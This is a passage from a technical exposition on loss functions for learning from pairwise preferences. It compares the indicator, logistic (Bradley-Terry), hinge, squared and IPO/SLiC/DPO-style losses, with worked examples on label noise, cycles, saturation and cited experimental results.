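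Even a label for every possible pair isn't enough to recover an order exactly. Braverman and Mossel consider a sports league in which every two teams play once and upsets occur at random. For two teams next to each other in the true order, the main evidence of which is better is the single game between them. If that game was an upset, the order that contradicts the fewest results will often have them the wrong way round. Braverman and Mossel prove that this order is still close to the true one. With n teams, it is very likely that no team is displaced by more than a constant multiple of log n places. If teams could play each other repeatedly, one could recover the exact order.

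Preference datasets for language models are much sparser than a league's results, and each response often appears in only one pair. A sufficiently flexible model can then fit every label, including the flipped ones, and reduce the indicator loss on the training data to zero. The symmetry of the loss does not prevent this memorising.

Ghosh and colleagues also found some loss of accuracy with limited data in their experiments. They trained linear classifiers on a breast cancer dataset with 683 cases, flipped 40% of the training labels and measured accuracy on clean test labels.

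| Loss | No flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Bounded sigmoid | 97.8% | 92.6% |
| Hinge | 96.8% | 88.8% |

Performance dropped with the symmetric losses too, though less than with the hinge loss. The results at 40% varied by three to five points between random splits of the data, so the one-point gap between the indicator and sigmoid losses is weak evidence that either is better.

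### Why minimising the count is hard

Because the indicator loss has no slope except at its jump, gradient descent started from random utilities stays where it is.

One could instead search for the best order directly. With 10 options there are 3.6 million possible orders, which a computer can check one by one, but with 20 there are about 2.4 billion billion. Cohen and colleagues proved that deciding whether some order reaches a given level of agreement with weighted preferences is NP-complete. Finding the best order is therefore NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (2010) notes that when every pair has a label, the task is a well-known graph problem. If each comparison is an arrow from winner to loser, the task is to find the smallest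 set of arrows to reverse so that no path along the arrows leads back to its start.

The difficulty comes from such cycles; without them, one can simply sort the options. If the labels put A above B, B above C and C above A, three orders contradict exactly one label each, so they have the same loss. (The logistic loss is lowest when all three utilities are equal, which is arguably a more sensible summary.) With thousands of overlapping cycles, choosing which label to contradict in one affects the others.

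NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the problem is easier when errors are random. For independent errors at a constant rate, Braverman and Mossel give a method that very probably finds the best order in polynomial time, where the time grows as a fixed power of the number of options. But the bound on that power grows as 1/γ⁴, where γ is the distance of the flip rate from one half. At a flip rate of 40%, γ is 0.1 and 1/γ⁴ is 10,000, so the guarantee is only of theoretical interest. Cohen and colleagues use simple greedy methods, which are more practical and are guaranteed to find a good order, but not always the best one.

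These methods order a fixed list, whereas preference learning usually needs a utility function that also scores new options. Fitting one is no easier. Nguyen and Sanner note that minimising the indicator loss is NP-hard for classifiers too, and they tried several search methods for linear classifiers. On a dataset with 683 points, logistic regression made 19 errors on the training data, and a systematic search found a solution with 10. On another with 1,473 points, the best solution the same search found within its five-minute limit had 459 errors, while a faster approximate method found one with 418. Searches like these are infeasible for a language model with billions of parameters.

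### Smoothing the step

The usual remedy is to replace the step with a steep sigmoid,

loss(z) = 1/(1 + e^(kz)),

where k sets the steepness. With k = 1 this is the bounded sigmoid loss, and as k grows it approaches the indicator loss. At z = 0.1, a comparison that the model gets right by a small difference costs 0.475 with k = 1, 0.269 with k = 10 and 0.00005 with k = 100. The loss is symmetric for every k, with K = 1, so the result about uniform flips holds at any steepness.

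But a large k brings back the original problem. The table gives the size of the slope for comparisons that the model contradicts by different amounts.

| Steepness | z = 0 | z = −0.1 | z = −0.5 | z = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.235 | 0.105 |
| k = 10 | 2.5 | 1.97 | 0.066 | 0.00000002 |
| k = 100 | 25 | 0.0045 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

With k = 100, only comparisons whose z is very close to zero affect training. The loss also has many local optima, which are solutions that no small step can improve even though much better ones exist elsewhere. With a small k, the loss has few local optima but approximates the count poorly.

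Nguyen and Sanner therefore raise k in stages. They start from the solution of a support vector machine, a classifier trained with the hinge loss, and minimise the smooth loss with k = 2. They then repeat the process with k = 20 and k = 200, starting each time from the previous solution. At each stage they alternate between gradient descent and trial changes to one weight at a time, in case there is a better solution near the local optimum. On most datasets this took about a second, compared with minutes for the approximate search. *Hide-and-Seek* (2020) describes a similar method for neural networks that make yes-or-no decisions internally. The slope of the sigmoid starts at 1 and rises slightly during training, until the sigmoid resembles a step. *A New Smooth Approximation to the Zero One Loss* (2015) proposes another smooth version of the loss, with a probabilistic interpretation.

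In Nguyen and Sanner's tests, the staged method reduced training errors more clearly than errors on new data. They added 10% noise to seven datasets, as random points that all had the same class label. The method had the lowest error on held-out data in five of them and did worse than the hinge loss in the other two. On a diabetes dataset, for instance, its error was 25.7%, against 28.4% for the best competitor. Without the added noise, it predicted about as well as the standard methods, so counting errors directly helped mainly when the data contained outliers.

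Steepness matters more when flip rates vary. The smooth loss never reaches zero, so it can't meet Ghosh and colleagues' condition of zero risk. But they prove that it still tolerates uneven flip rates below one half if the steepness k is large enough and some available function contradicts no correct label. How large k must be depends on the problem, and they suggest choosing it by cross-validation. In their experiments, they tried k values of 2 and 4 for uniform flips and 4, 8 and 12 for uneven ones.

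In preference learning, the steepness k is hard to separate from the scale of the utilities, because doubling all the utilities has the same effect on the loss as doubling k. Training can therefore make the sigmoid steeper by spreading the utilities further apart. Controlling the steepness requires fixing the scale of the utilities or penalising large ones. With DPO's implicit utilities, multiplying k by ten is the same as multiplying β by ten, so raising the steepness in stages also changes the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

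## The logistic loss and why large utility differences stop counting

The indicator loss depends only on the order of the utilities, so it doesn't determine their scale. The logistic loss does, because it ties each utility difference to a probability. The more often people choose A over B, the larger the difference between the utilities of A and B. For strong preferences, however, the probability is already close to 100%, so increasing the difference further has almost no observable effect.

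### Deriving the loss from the Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, but the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it to rate chess players in 1928. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect many ways of arriving at it. One, by the statistician I. J. Good, starts from how odds should combine. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. When odds multiply, their logarithms add, and log-odds that add up along every chain of options must be differences between numbers attached to the options. If we call these numbers utilities, then

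log(P(A) / (1 − P(A))) = utility(A) − utility(B),

and solving for P(A) gives σ(utility(A) − utility(B)).

Under this model, a recorded label has probability σ(z). If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms, σ(z_1) · σ(z_2) · …, and maximum likelihood picks the utilities that make the product as large as possible. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum to minimise:

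−log σ(z_1) − log σ(z_2) − …

Since −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), each term is the logistic loss of one comparison.

Now take a single pair where people choose A with probability p, and let z be the utility of A minus that of B. The expected loss is

p · log(1 + e^(−z)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + e^z),

and its slope is σ(z) − p. The slope is negative while σ(z) is below p and positive once it is above, so the loss is lowest where σ(z) = p, which means

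z = log(p / (1 − p)).

A 60% majority gives a utility difference of 0.41, a 90% majority 2.20 and a 99% majority 4.60. A loss is proper if the best prediction is always the true probability. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization*, show that DPO belongs to a large family of methods that combine a proper loss with a model of how people choose.

### Errors reveal the size of a preference

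If people never made mistakes, they would choose A every time, whether it was slightly better than B or much better. The size of the preference shows only in how often they choose the worse option. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a version of this for comparisons between clips of behaviour. With unlimited data, we can learn more about the reward from comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise than from error-free comparisons, because error-free ones reveal only the order of the clips.

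Skalse and colleagues warn that the inferred sizes of utility differences depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the difference behind a 60% majority counts as 1, the difference behind a 95% majority is 7.3 under logistic noise and 6.5 under Gaussian noise. If 5% of labels also flip at random on top of the logistic noise, no majority can exceed 95%, and reaching exactly 95% would require an infinite difference. Hamilton and colleagues note that the logistic and Gaussian models usually give very similar fits in practice. But the inferred sizes differ more for lopsided pairs, where a 99.9% majority implies a difference of 17 under logistic noise and 12 under Gaussian noise. The order of the options is much less sensitive to the choice of curve than the sizes are.

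### Three options under two losses

Suppose people vote ten times on each pair of three options, A, B and C. A beats B by 6 to 4, B beats C by 6 to 4, and C beats A by 9 to 1. The majorities form a cycle, so every ranking contradicts at least one of them.

| Order, best first | Votes contradicted |
|---|---|
| C, A, B | 11 |
| B, C, A | 11 |
| C, B, A | 13 |
| A, B, C | 17 |
| A, C, B | 19 |
| B, A, C | 19 |

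The indicator loss is lowest for C, A, B and for B, C, A, and it gives no reason to choose between them.

For the logistic loss, the slope of the total loss with respect to an option's utility is the option's expected number of wins under the model minus its actual number. At the minimum, the two are equal for every option (Butler and Whelan, 2000, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*). Here A has 7 wins, B has 10 and C has 13. If B's utility is 0, the minimum is at about 0.42 for C and −0.42 for A. C's expected wins are then 6.0 of its ten votes against B and 7.0 of its ten against A, for a total of 13.

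The logistic loss therefore ranks the options C, B, A. This ranking contradicts 13 votes when 11 was possible, and it goes against the majority on two of the three pairs. The logistic loss produces it because it depends on the size of the 9–1 win. Putting B in the middle allows C to be well above A, while each 6–4 majority is contradicted by only a small difference in utility. Once C is ahead of A, separating them further does not reduce the indicator loss.

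Which answer is right depends on how the errors arise. If they come from close calls, a 9–1 result is evidence of a large difference, so it makes sense to use its size. If every label has the same chance of being flipped, the order with the fewest contradictions is the most likely one. We can't tell which case applies from the 30 votes, because they are only about 1.2 times as probable under the best Bradley-Terry fit as under a constant flip rate of 37%.

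### Three things that level off

People often say the logistic loss "saturates", which can refer to the choice probability, the gradient or the information in a label. The table shows all three.

| z | Probability σ(z) | Size of gradient 1 − σ(z) | Information σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
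| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Under the logistic loss, the predicted preference probability levels off as the utility difference grows in either direction. The gradient approaches zero only for pairs the model ranks correctly by a wide margin, and stays close to its maximum for pairs it ranks incorrectly by a wide margin. A comparison gives the most information about the utility difference when the two utilities are equal, and less as they move apart.

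### The probability: strong preferences look alike

Doubling the utility difference from 4 to 8 raises the probability that a person chooses the better option, A, from 98.2% to 99.97%. If 50 people compare the pair and all choose A, we learn that the difference is probably large, but not how large, because the chance of all 50 choosing A is already 40% at a difference of 4 and rises to 98% at 8.

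When the true probability is near 0 or 1, a small error in estimating it becomes a large error in the utility difference. If the true probability is 50% and we estimate 51%, the estimated difference is 0.04 instead of 0. If the true probability is 98.2% and we estimate 99.2%, the estimated difference is 4.8 instead of 4.0, an error twenty times as large.

The logistic loss barely distinguishes one large utility difference from another, which does no harm when only the order matters but is a problem when a decision depends on comparing differences. Suppose a robot can either get B for certain or toss a coin between A and C, where A is the best of the three and C the worst. The coin toss is better on average only if A's lead over B exceeds B's lead over C. If both leads are large, people will choose A over B and B over C almost every time, and their choices won't show which lead is larger.

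The second stage of RLHF also uses the sizes of utility differences. In its exact solution, a utility difference d multiplies the relative probability of two responses by e^(d/β). With β = 2, that factor is 7.4 for a difference of 4 and 55 for a difference of 8. The language model's behavior can therefore depend heavily on a number that the comparisons barely determine. One remedy is to collect signals of how strong each preference is, in addition to the choice itself. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses such signals and reduces to the ordinary logistic loss where there are none.

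### Unanimous votes and infinite utilities

If A beats B by 10 to 0, then p = 1 and the formula log(p / (1 − p)) gives infinity. The logistic loss then has no minimum, because every increase in z lowers it a little further.

Butler and Whelan cite L. R. Ford's 1957 condition for all the utilities to be finite. However the options are divided into two groups, each group must have won at least one comparison against the other. Suppose D joins the three options above and loses every vote. Its best utility is then minus infinity, while the differences between A, B and C stay the same. If D wins a single vote, its utility becomes finite. Butler and Whelan also warn that when fitting software reaches its step limit, the usual reason is that some utilities have no finite best value.

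Datasets for language models are an extreme case, since most pairs have a single label and so are unanimous by default. A sufficiently flexible reward model can satisfy every comparison and keep lowering the loss by spreading the utilities apart, though the spread grows more and more slowly. For a single pair with a large z, training for ten times as many steps at the same step size adds only about 2.3 to the difference. The scale of the utilities then depends not just on what people chose but also on other factors, such as how long training lasted.

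A common fix is to add a small penalty for large utilities. For simple vote counts, one can also add half a vote to each side. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) does this when estimating log-odds. A 10–0 result then gives a difference of log(10.5/0.5) = 3.0, and a 100–0 result gives 5.3. Both numbers are finite, but they depend as much on the added half vote as on the data.

### The gradient: satisfied pairs fade and contradicted ones don't

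Once the model satisfies a comparison by a wide margin, that comparison hardly affects training. Training therefore concentrates on the comparisons the model still gets wrong, which helps when the labels are reliable. For example, a reward model that already scores a polite answer well above an insult gains little from a thousand more such pairs. Their gradients are small, so the difficult pairs have more influence on the updates.

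But the model can also contradict a label because the label is wrong. Suppose 100 people compare a good essay with the same essay cut off halfway, and the model scores the complete essay 6 higher. 99 people choose the complete essay and one misclicks. Each correct label pushes the difference up with a strength of 0.0025, so the 99 together push with 0.24. The misclick pushes it down with 0.9975, about four times as much, so the difference falls until the two sides balance at log 99 = 4.6. Keeping the difference at 6 would take 403 correct labels for each wrong one.

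This strong reaction is correct under the Bradley-Terry model, because a difference of 6 would produce about one reversal in 400, rather than one in 100. But the logistic loss also treats a misclick like a genuine choice, even though a misclick provides no evidence about the essays.

A single wrong label still has a limited effect, because the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size. At z = −6, the slope of the squared loss is 14 in size, and that of the exponential loss is 403.

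### Pairs that look alike to the model

In a reward model, the size of an update also depends on how different the two options are in the model's internal representation. For example, a simple model of essay quality might set the utility to a weight times the number of spelling mistakes. In nine comparisons, the teacher prefers the essay with one fewer mistake. In a tenth, one essay has 20 fewer mistakes, but the label is recorded the wrong way round. If the weight starts at zero, the slope of the loss in z has magnitude 0.5 for all ten comparisons. But changing the weight alters z 20 times as much in the tenth comparison as in each of the others, so the tenth has a stronger effect on the weight than the other nine together. The logistic loss is lowest when each extra mistake raises the utility by 0.06. The fitted model therefore ranks essays with more mistakes higher, contradicting nine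 of the ten labels, whereas minimising the indicator loss would rank essays with fewer mistakes higher.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the same thing happens in reward models built on language models. The layer that produces the reward takes the network's final internal state, a long list of numbers, and computes a weighted sum. For the weights in this layer, the size of the gradient is exactly

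(1 − σ(z)) · (distance between the internal states for the two responses).

Xie and colleagues derive a similar product as an upper limit for the rest of the network, assuming the network responds smoothly to changes in its parameters. When they grouped pairs with nearly the same z, gradients within each group grew with the distance.

The model therefore learns less from subtle differences. Two computer programs that differ in one faulty line produce nearly the same internal state in the model, so it learns little from comparing them, even when it ranks the faulty one higher. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request produce very different internal states, which leads to a large update. On RewardBench, a collection of pairs for testing reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances between internal states and the smallest gradients.

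Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, divides each comparison's loss by this distance, relative to a running average. They tested it with two small language models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher than with the ordinary logistic loss. Accuracy on reasoning rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points, but accuracy in some other categories fell slightly. In one setting, chat accuracy fell from 86.0% to 83.8%.

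The gains are concentrated in reasoning, which fits the explanation well. But NormBT also increases the weight of wrong labels on nearly identical responses, and annotators who skim can easily miss a single faulty line. It is therefore best suited to carefully checked data.

### The information: close pairs teach the most about size

Information here means Fisher information, which measures how precisely one label determines the utility difference. With n labels, the typical error of the estimate is about 1/√(n · information). Reducing this error to 0.5 takes 16 labels if the true difference is 0, 38 if it is 2, 226 if it is 4 and about 12,000 if it is 8.

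When labels follow the model, the information is also the average squared gradient, so a pair can sometimes produce a large gradient and still have little information. At a difference of 8, a reversed label has a gradient close to 1, but only one label in 3,000 is reversed. The other 2,999 add almost nothing to the average.

Sun and colleagues conclude from a formula with p · (1 − p) in the denominator that annotators should compare responses that are relatively close in reward. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to online RLHF, where people keep comparing new responses while the language model trains. Some methods compare each new response with one from an older, weaker model. Suppose two new responses have utilities 6 and 7 higher than the old one. They would beat it 99.75% and 99.91% of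 the time, so they are very hard to tell apart from these comparisons. People comparing the two directly would choose the better one 73% of the time. Earlier guarantees for such methods required the number of comparisons to grow exponentially with the range of the utilities. Chen and colleagues periodically replace the older model with the newly trained one, and prove that the number then grows only polynomially.

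Close pairs are less useful if the aim is only to rank the options correctly. When the true difference is 0.1, a label favours the better option only 52.5% of the time, whereas at a difference of 4 a single label is almost always right. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) simulated comparisons between 16 items. The fitted model ranked the items more accurately when the true utilities were spread out evenly in the same order, especially when there were few comparisons. In another simulation, accuracy was poor when the rejected options were nearly always very bad or nearly always very good, because the comparisons then linked some items only weakly to the rest. A sensible dataset therefore contains a chain of moderately close comparisons that connects the worst options to the best.

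An even split also doesn't guarantee that a label is informative. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard because the options are close from those where the difference is hidden, such as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. In Xing's model, an attention factor multiplies the true difference before the annotator chooses. If the factor is 0.5, annotators respond to only half of the difference, and telling which of two fairly close options is better takes about four times as many labels. If it is zero, the votes split evenly whatever the true difference, but the logistic loss treats the two answers as equally good. More votes of the same kind won't correct this, but more time or better tools for annotators might.

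### What the fit recovers when the model is false

Software will minimise the logistic loss whether or not people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Pukdee and colleagues work out what it finds. For a pair with true choice probability p and fitted probability q = σ(z), define the mismatch as

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The logistic risk equals a constant plus the average divergence over all pairs, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. If some utility function can match all the choice probabilities, the divergence is zero for every pair and the weights don't matter. Otherwise the fit is a compromise that gives more weight to the pairs people compare most often.

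Suppose the three options from before keep the same percentages, but there are 100 votes on A against B, 100 on B against C and only 10 on C against A. The best order under the logistic loss is now A, B, C, with gaps of 0.20, which reverses the earlier result. The model puts A above C although C still wins 90% of their direct comparisons. The indicator loss also switches to A, B, C, so neither loss protects against an unbalanced choice of pairs.

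Xing proves that some utility function fits if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. In the example, the log-odds are 0.41 for A over B, 0.41 for B over C and 2.20 for C over A. They add up to 3.0, so no set of utilities can reproduce all three percentages.

The logistic loss can fail this test even without cycles, when every majority is correct. In an example adapted from Xing, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B and A over C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because that difference is much easier to notice. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the logistic loss puts B first, about 0.12 ahead of A, because B has the most wins overall. The indicator loss finds the correct order, which agrees with all three majorities. Using the size of the majorities makes the result worse here because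 it reflects how noticeable a difference is rather than how much it matters.

Random label flips also break the model. With a flip rate of 5%, fitting with the logistic loss turns true utility differences of 1, 3 and 6 into estimates of 0.89, 2.28 and 2.90, so the smallest shrinks by about a tenth and the largest by about half. The estimates also no longer add up, since two steps of 3 total 4.56 but a direct comparison of the two ends gives 2.90. Correcting for this requires a loss that includes the flip rate.

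Xing looked for such failures in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. Excluding ties and pairs of models with few votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, significantly more than the 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The Bradley-Terry model is therefore slightly wrong for these votes. Xing cautions that pooling votes from different people and prompts can create cycles even if nobody overlooks anything.

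Passing the test doesn't prove that the utilities measure quality. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two separate sources. A developer might, for instance, take every chosen response from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model. The best-fitting utility is then

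utility(y) = log(probability that the strong model writes y / probability that the weak model writes y),

up to a constant. A response that the strong model writes 20 times as often as the weak one gets a utility of log 20 = 3.0, whether or not any reader would prefer it.

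## Hinge, squared and margin losses as alternatives

Under the logistic loss, a 99% majority gives a utility difference of 4.6 and a unanimous vote gives an infinite one. Other losses turn the same votes into different numbers. Suppose people choose A over B with probability p, and let z be the utility of A minus that of B. The expected loss is

p · loss(z) + (1 − p) · loss(−z),

and the best utility difference is the z that makes it smallest.

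For the exponential loss, the slope of the expected loss is −p · e^(−z) + (1 − p) · e^z. It is zero when e^(2z) = p/(1 − p), so the best z is half the log-odds. For the squared loss, the slope is 2z − 2(2p − 1), which gives z = 2p − 1. For the hinge loss, the expected loss between −1 and 1 is 1 − (2p − 1) · z, which falls linearly in z if p is above one half. Beyond z = 1, the majority's labels add no loss while the loss from the minority's labels keeps rising, so the minimum is at 1.

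| Loss | Best z | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | infinite |
| Exponential | half the log-odds | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.30 | infinite |
| Squared (target 1) | 2p − 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Hinge | 1 for any majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

The exponential loss preserves the same information as the logistic loss, since doubling its utility differences gives the log-odds. Its drawback is that labels the model strongly contradicts produce extremely large losses.

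The squared loss gives strong majorities similar score differences, although one can still recover the split from the difference z using p = (1 + z)/2. Going from 90% to 99% adds 0.18 to the difference, compared with 2.4 under the logistic loss. The best differences for separate pairs also don't add up when people follow the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each, the model implies that A beats C 98.8% of the time. Minimizing the squared loss separately for each pair gives differences of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.98, although the first two total 1.6. Fitting all three pairs together, with equally many votes on each, gives 0.59, 0.59 and 1.18.

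Tang and colleagues point out that the compromise values the squared loss produces are each option's win rate against a random option from the dataset, up to a constant (and, with a target of 1, a factor of 2). This holds for any preferences, even cyclic ones. But a win rate depends on the other options in the dataset. In a dataset full of terrible answers, a good answer and an excellent one both win nearly always, so their utilities end up close together.

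The hinge loss ignores the size of the majority on a single pair, but vote counts matter somewhat when pairs overlap. In the earlier example, A beat B by 6 to 4, B beat C by 6 to 4, and C beat A by 9 to 1. The squared loss orders the options C, B, A in equal steps of 0.2, the same order as the logistic loss. The hinge loss puts C exactly 1 above A, with B anywhere between them.

### One family of losses

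In 2024, Tang and colleagues put these methods into one family. Any convex function can serve as a pairwise loss if it slopes downward at z = 0, so that training pushes a tied pair the right way. Besides the logistic loss (DPO), the squared loss (IPO) and the hinge loss (SLiC), they list three that no language-model method had used at the time:

- the exponential loss, familiar from the classification algorithm AdaBoost
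- the truncated quadratic, max(0, 1 − z)², which behaves like the squared loss but doesn't penalise overshooting
- the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^z)²

The Savage loss is not convex, since it never exceeds 1. It equals (1 − σ(z))², the squared error of the predicted probability, and its expected value is lowest when z equals the log-odds. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2025) uses the same squared error to limit the damage from corrupted labels. IPO also uses a squared loss, but applies it to the utility difference, where it has no upper limit.

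In DPO-style training, z starts at zero, where the model still equals the reference model. Near that point, every smooth loss f looks like a parabola:

f(z) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · z + ½ · f″(0) · z².

The second term rewards moving towards the chosen response, and the third penalises moving away from the reference model. The ratio of f″(0) to |f′(0)| therefore measures how strongly a loss keeps the model close to the reference. It is 1 for the squared and exponential losses and ½ for the logistic loss, so early in training DPO with β = 0.2 should behave like the squared loss with β = 0.1.

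Above z = 1, the hinge loss is flat and the squared loss increases, so at the same β both should keep the model closer to the reference than the logistic and exponential losses do.

### The hinge loss in SLiC

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts with the loss

max(0, δ − log p(chosen) + log p(rejected)) − λ · log p(target).

With δ = 1, the first term falls to zero once the chosen summary is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. Unlike in DPO, the log-probability difference does not include a reference model. The second term, weighted by λ, takes its place by rewarding the model for keeping a target text probable, either a human-written summary or the best of the model's own attempts.

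The data were 64,000 human comparisons of summaries written by other models. Zhao and colleagues either trained on these directly or used them to train an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, which then labelled pairs of the new model's own summaries. The table gives the share of posts for which the same ranking model ranked the new model's summary above a human-written one.

| Training of the 770-million-parameter model | Win rate | Average words |
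|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human summaries only | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| Further fine-tuning on chosen summaries | 51.7% | 31.2 |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight attempts | 65.4% | 28.3 |
| SLiC on the human comparisons | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| SLiC on the model's own ranked summaries | 86.2% | 38.0 |

The judge had chosen the training pairs for the last row, which inflates that row's result. Human raters also favored SLiC, though, picking its summary as the best of four in 73% of 100 cases. They preferred SLiC to an RLHF model with 6 billion parameters 66% of the time, but SLiC's summaries were slightly longer, and the win rates were similar once Zhao and colleagues controlled for length. When SLiC was trained directly on the human comparisons, its summaries kept getting longer without leveling off.

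None of these tests isolates the effect of the hinge loss, because Zhao and colleagues did not train the same model on the same pairs with a logistic loss. The improvement over fine-tuning shows that rejected summaries are useful, which supports DPO equally.

### IPO and the case for a bounded target

The case for the squared loss starts from a general objective. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider methods that maximise

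average of Ψ(probability of winning) − β · (drift from the reference model),

where Ψ is any function that never decreases. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO both amount to choosing the log-odds as Ψ. But log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. For a response that always wins, the log-odds are infinite and outweigh any penalty for drift.

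IPO, or identity preference optimization, makes Ψ the identity, so the reward is the win probability itself and can't exceed 1. Azar and colleagues show that one can maximise this objective by minimising

(h − 1/(2β))²

over the labelled pairs, where h is the log ratio for the chosen response minus the log ratio for the rejected one, and z = β · h. The target for z is therefore ½. This is the same loss as one with a target of 1 and β twice as large.

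Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and everybody prefers A. DPO's best solution gives A a probability of 100%, however large β is. IPO's best solution gives A a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 99.3% for β = 0.1, 62% for β = 1 and 51% for β = 10, so a larger β still keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Whole populations are rarely unanimous, but small samples often are. If 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen voters will all choose A 51% of the time. Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF avoids the worst effects because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the infinite utilities that would best fit unanimous labels. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

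Their experiments use tiny problems with three or four options and no language model. In one, the data contain one comparison for each pair of three options, with A beating B, B beating C and A beating C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved all the probability to A at every β they tried. IPO's best solution for β = 1 gives the three options 45%, 32% and 23%.

Another example from Azar and colleagues is less convincing. Option 4 beats each of the other three 75% of the time, while option 1 beats option 2 99% of the time but loses to options 3 and 4. At β = 0.1, training with IPO led to option 4 and training with DPO to option 1, which they attribute to the extreme 99% preference. But with equally many votes on every pair, minimizing the logistic loss ranks options by total wins, which also puts option 4 first. The difference must have come from something other than the minimum of the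 loss, such as the sampling of pairs or the length of training.

### What a bounded target does not bound

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticizes IPO for limiting only the probability ratio between two responses, and not how far either one drifts from the reference model. As with DPO, both responses can become less probable without changing the loss. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studies how DPO can make chosen responses less probable, and its analysis also covers IPO, SLiC and the rest of the family.

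*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that the lost probability can go to responses outside the dataset. Suppose the data compare only A and B, and the target makes A 1.65 times as probable as B. Probabilities of 62% and 38% satisfy this, but so do 6.2% and 3.8%, with the other 90% going to a response C that no one has judged. If the reference model gives C zero probability, the drift is infinite even though the loss is at its minimum. Azar and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, but they assume that the dataset covers every response the model can give, which is never true of a language model.

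A fixed target can also be too small, because it specifies only how far the model should move from the reference model. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 20 times as probable as the chosen one, a log ratio of −3, and the target for h is 2. At zero loss the log ratio is −1, so the model still prefers the rejected response by 2.7 to 1. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, to avoid this, the target must exceed the reference model's bias toward the rejected response on every pair.

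*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects to giving all pairs the same target, since this exaggerates slight preferences and understates strong ones. In the table of best differences, a 60% majority gets a smaller z than a 99% one, but only because labels on the same pair contradict each other. When each pair has one label, a flexible model can reach the target on all of them, so it learns the same difference for slight and strong preferences.

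Despite these objections, the original argument still holds for pairs in the dataset, where the squared loss does prevent runaway differences. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) adopts IPO for this reason. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative to changing the loss. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, they train several models DPO-style on separate parts of the data and combine them pessimistically, favouring responses on which the models agree.

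### How the losses compare in practice

Tang and colleagues compared the losses most directly, using a summarisation dataset with human labels. They trained models with all six losses over a wide range of β, for 20,000 steps each, and tested them every 2,000 steps. An 11-billion-parameter preference model judged the summaries against those of a fixed baseline.

For all six losses, quality rose and then fell as the model drifted from its starting point. The curves looked much the same, with similar peaks at similar amounts of drift. The losses differed mainly in the best β, which was about 1 for the squared loss and the truncated quadratic and mostly around 10 for the others. At large β, these two quadratic losses also kept the model closest to its starting point, while at small β the amount of drift differed little between losses.

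The gap in β seems to depend more on the slope at larger z than on the parabola near zero. The parabola does not explain the gap because it predicts a factor of two between the squared and logistic losses and no difference between the squared and exponential losses, yet the exponential loss behaved like the logistic one.

In a second test, a prompted language model compared 2,000 summaries. This time every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and their peak quality was again similar. If quality changes after a switch from DPO to IPO at a fixed β, the cause may therefore be a change in regularisation rather than a better loss. Tang and colleagues did not vary the share of wrong labels, so their result doesn't show which loss works best when labels are wrong.

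### Margins and scales for individual pairs

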